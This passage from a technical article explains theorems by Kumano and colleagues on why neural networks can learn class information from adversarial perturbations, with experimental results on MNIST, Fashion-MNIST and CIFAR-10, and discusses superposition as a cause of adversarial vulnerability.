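where every λₙ is positive. The decision boundary is therefore flat. The most effective attack towards a target label t, which is +1 or −1, moves the input along S = Σ λₙyₙxₙ, with a plus sign for t = +1 and a minus sign for t = −1. In other words, the perturbation is ε · t · S/‖S‖.

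A second network trains on the perturbed examples with their target labels. By the same theorem, it classifies z by a weighted sum of tₙ · ⟨xₙ + Δₙ, z⟩. If the targets are random, the image part, tₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩, has a random sign, so these terms largely cancel. In the perturbation part, the target appears twice, once as the label and once in Δₙ. Since tₙ² = 1, every example contributes a positive multiple of ⟨S, z⟩, so these terms add up. The first network uses the same quantity, ⟨S, z⟩, to classify z.

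Suppose there are N = 10,000 perpendicular examples of equal length and weight in d = 1,000,000 dimensions. Moving one of them to the decision boundary requires a perturbation of length √(d/N) = 10. Suppose the perturbations have a length of only 0.5, and a test input's overlap with every example has the same size q and the sign of that example's label. The image part then averages about 0.01q in either direction, while the perturbation part averages 0.05q in the correct direction. The second network therefore agrees with the first, even though the perturbations it was trained on were far too small to change the first network's answers.

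The outcome differs when a test input equals one of the training examples. The image part then has magnitude 100 and the sign of the assigned label, while the perturbation part has magnitude only 5, so the second network gives the assigned label. Kumano and colleagues' theorem excludes such inputs, which closely resemble a few training examples and barely resemble the rest.

Giving every example the opposite label is a harder case than random targets, because the image part equals −q instead of canceling. By the same formula, the perturbation part outweighs it only when ε is larger than 10, the length that changes the first network's answers. The main theorems don't cover this case, which corresponds to the permutation set of Ilyas and colleagues. Kumano and colleagues treat it separately, with an added assumption about which features standard networks use.

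The theorem requires examples to be nearly perpendicular, which is a severe restriction. The overlap between any two examples can be at most γ³/(3N) of their squared length. For random inputs with 10,000 coordinates, a typical overlap is 1/100 of the squared length, so the theorem allows at most about 33 examples. This requirement also keeps ε well below √(d/N).

Kumano and colleagues also tested less common kinds of perturbation on real images. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images for models trained on perturbed images with wrong labels and for models trained on random noise with perturbations added.

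| Dataset | A few pixels, random targets | A few pixels, next class | ℓ2 limit, random targets | ℓ2 limit, next class | ℓ2 perturbations on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4% | 0.71% | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 1.31% | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

On CIFAR-10, a new network learned a good deal about the classes from changes to a few pixels. It learned nothing about them from perturbations added to noise, but on the two simpler datasets such perturbations raised accuracy to nearly three times chance or more. A network can therefore learn something about clothes or digits without seeing a picture of either.

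The theory doesn't require the labels to be related to the images. In a test on artificial data, Kumano and colleagues trained the first network on random inputs with random labels, so there were no class features to find. A second network, trained on 10,000 other random inputs with perturbations added, classified the first network's training inputs with 99% accuracy, so the perturbations contained information about that training set. This is a larger version of Wallace's experiment with 32 random points. It means the proof explains how one network passes on what it has learned, whether or not that is useful on new data.

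### The same result for wide networks

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, NeurIPS 2024) dropped the condition on the examples and assumed a very wide network instead. Both papers analyze two-class classification by a two-layer network whose first layer is trained by gradient flow.

| Assumption | Kumano and colleagues, ICLR | Kumano and colleagues, NeurIPS |
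|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Nearly perpendicular | Any |
| Width | Any | At least of order d², more for longer training |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU without biases | ReLU or leaky ReLU, biases allowed |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Attack | Follows the flat decision boundary | One gradient step on the loss |
| Limit on ε | Of order √(d/N), with a small constant | None |

In networks wide enough for the neural tangent kernel to stay nearly constant, almost every neuron keeps responding to the same inputs as at the start. With the simplest loss, minus the label times the score, the perturbation of an example xₙ then points along

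(T/N) · Σ yₖ · Φ(xₙ, xₖ) · xₖ + ξₙ,

up to its sign, where T is the training time. For the ReLU, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a random neuron responds to both examples, so training examples similar to xₙ count for more. The remainder ξₙ comes mainly from the initial weights. Its length stays roughly constant, while the sum can grow in proportion to T and √d. This is again a split into a part from the data and an initial-weight component, with training examples in place of features.

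Kumano and colleagues prove that a second network, trained on the perturbations alone or on perturbed examples with random targets, classifies an input the same way as the first network if the input meets three conditions. Two conditions require the input to lie far enough from the approximate decision boundaries of the two networks. The third requires these approximate boundaries to classify the input the same way, which assumes much of what one would like to prove. The third condition holds, for instance, when the signs of the input's overlaps with the training examples consistently match the signs of those examples' labels, or are consistently opposite to them.

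The required width is very large. For CIFAR-10, d² is about 9.4 million, before accounting for training time. But in a simulation with 100 input dimensions, 100 neurons were enough. Kumano and colleagues also point out that their sums contain only training images. Deep networks build more abstract features from images, and attacks on them presumably exploit those too.

### Features that share directions

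A network may also have to mix features because it has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Interpretability researchers call this *superposition*. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. According to Elimadi, Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit this interference, and found that adversarial training reduces superposition.

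Suppose a layer stores 100 features as unit vectors in 20 dimensions, arranged to interfere as little as possible. The squared overlaps of one feature with the other 99 add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4 on average. An attacker who leaves that feature alone and changes the others by a total ℓ2 length of ε can shift its reading by 2ε, while changing the feature directly by ε shifts it by only ε. If the attacker can instead change each of the other features by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the 99 small overlaps can add up to a shift of about 20ε.

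In an August 2026 study, Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network abandons non-robust features and so has fewer features to store. In the first experiment with the network that compresses 100 numbers into 20, all 100 numbers had the same distribution, and adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than standard networks did at each of four levels of sparsity. The features they kept tended to lie in opposite pairs, which causes little harm because each feature pushes the reading of its opposite below zero, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

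That experiment supports only half of the explanation. The 100 features were statistically identical, so none was less robust than another before training, and the network dropped some even though there were no non-robust ones to drop. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features, leaving out higher and lower levels where the two kinds of training behaved similarly. The second experiment, in which the network dropped exactly the 70 scaled-down numbers, shows only that adversarial training makes the network ignore weak inputs. The measure of superposition, the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of neurons, would also fall if adversarial training only made the weights smaller.

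Widening a layer should eliminate interference from superposition once the layer has a dimension for every feature. Extra width would not remove the dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li describe, because these form even though the features are perpendicular and the network has more neurons than features.
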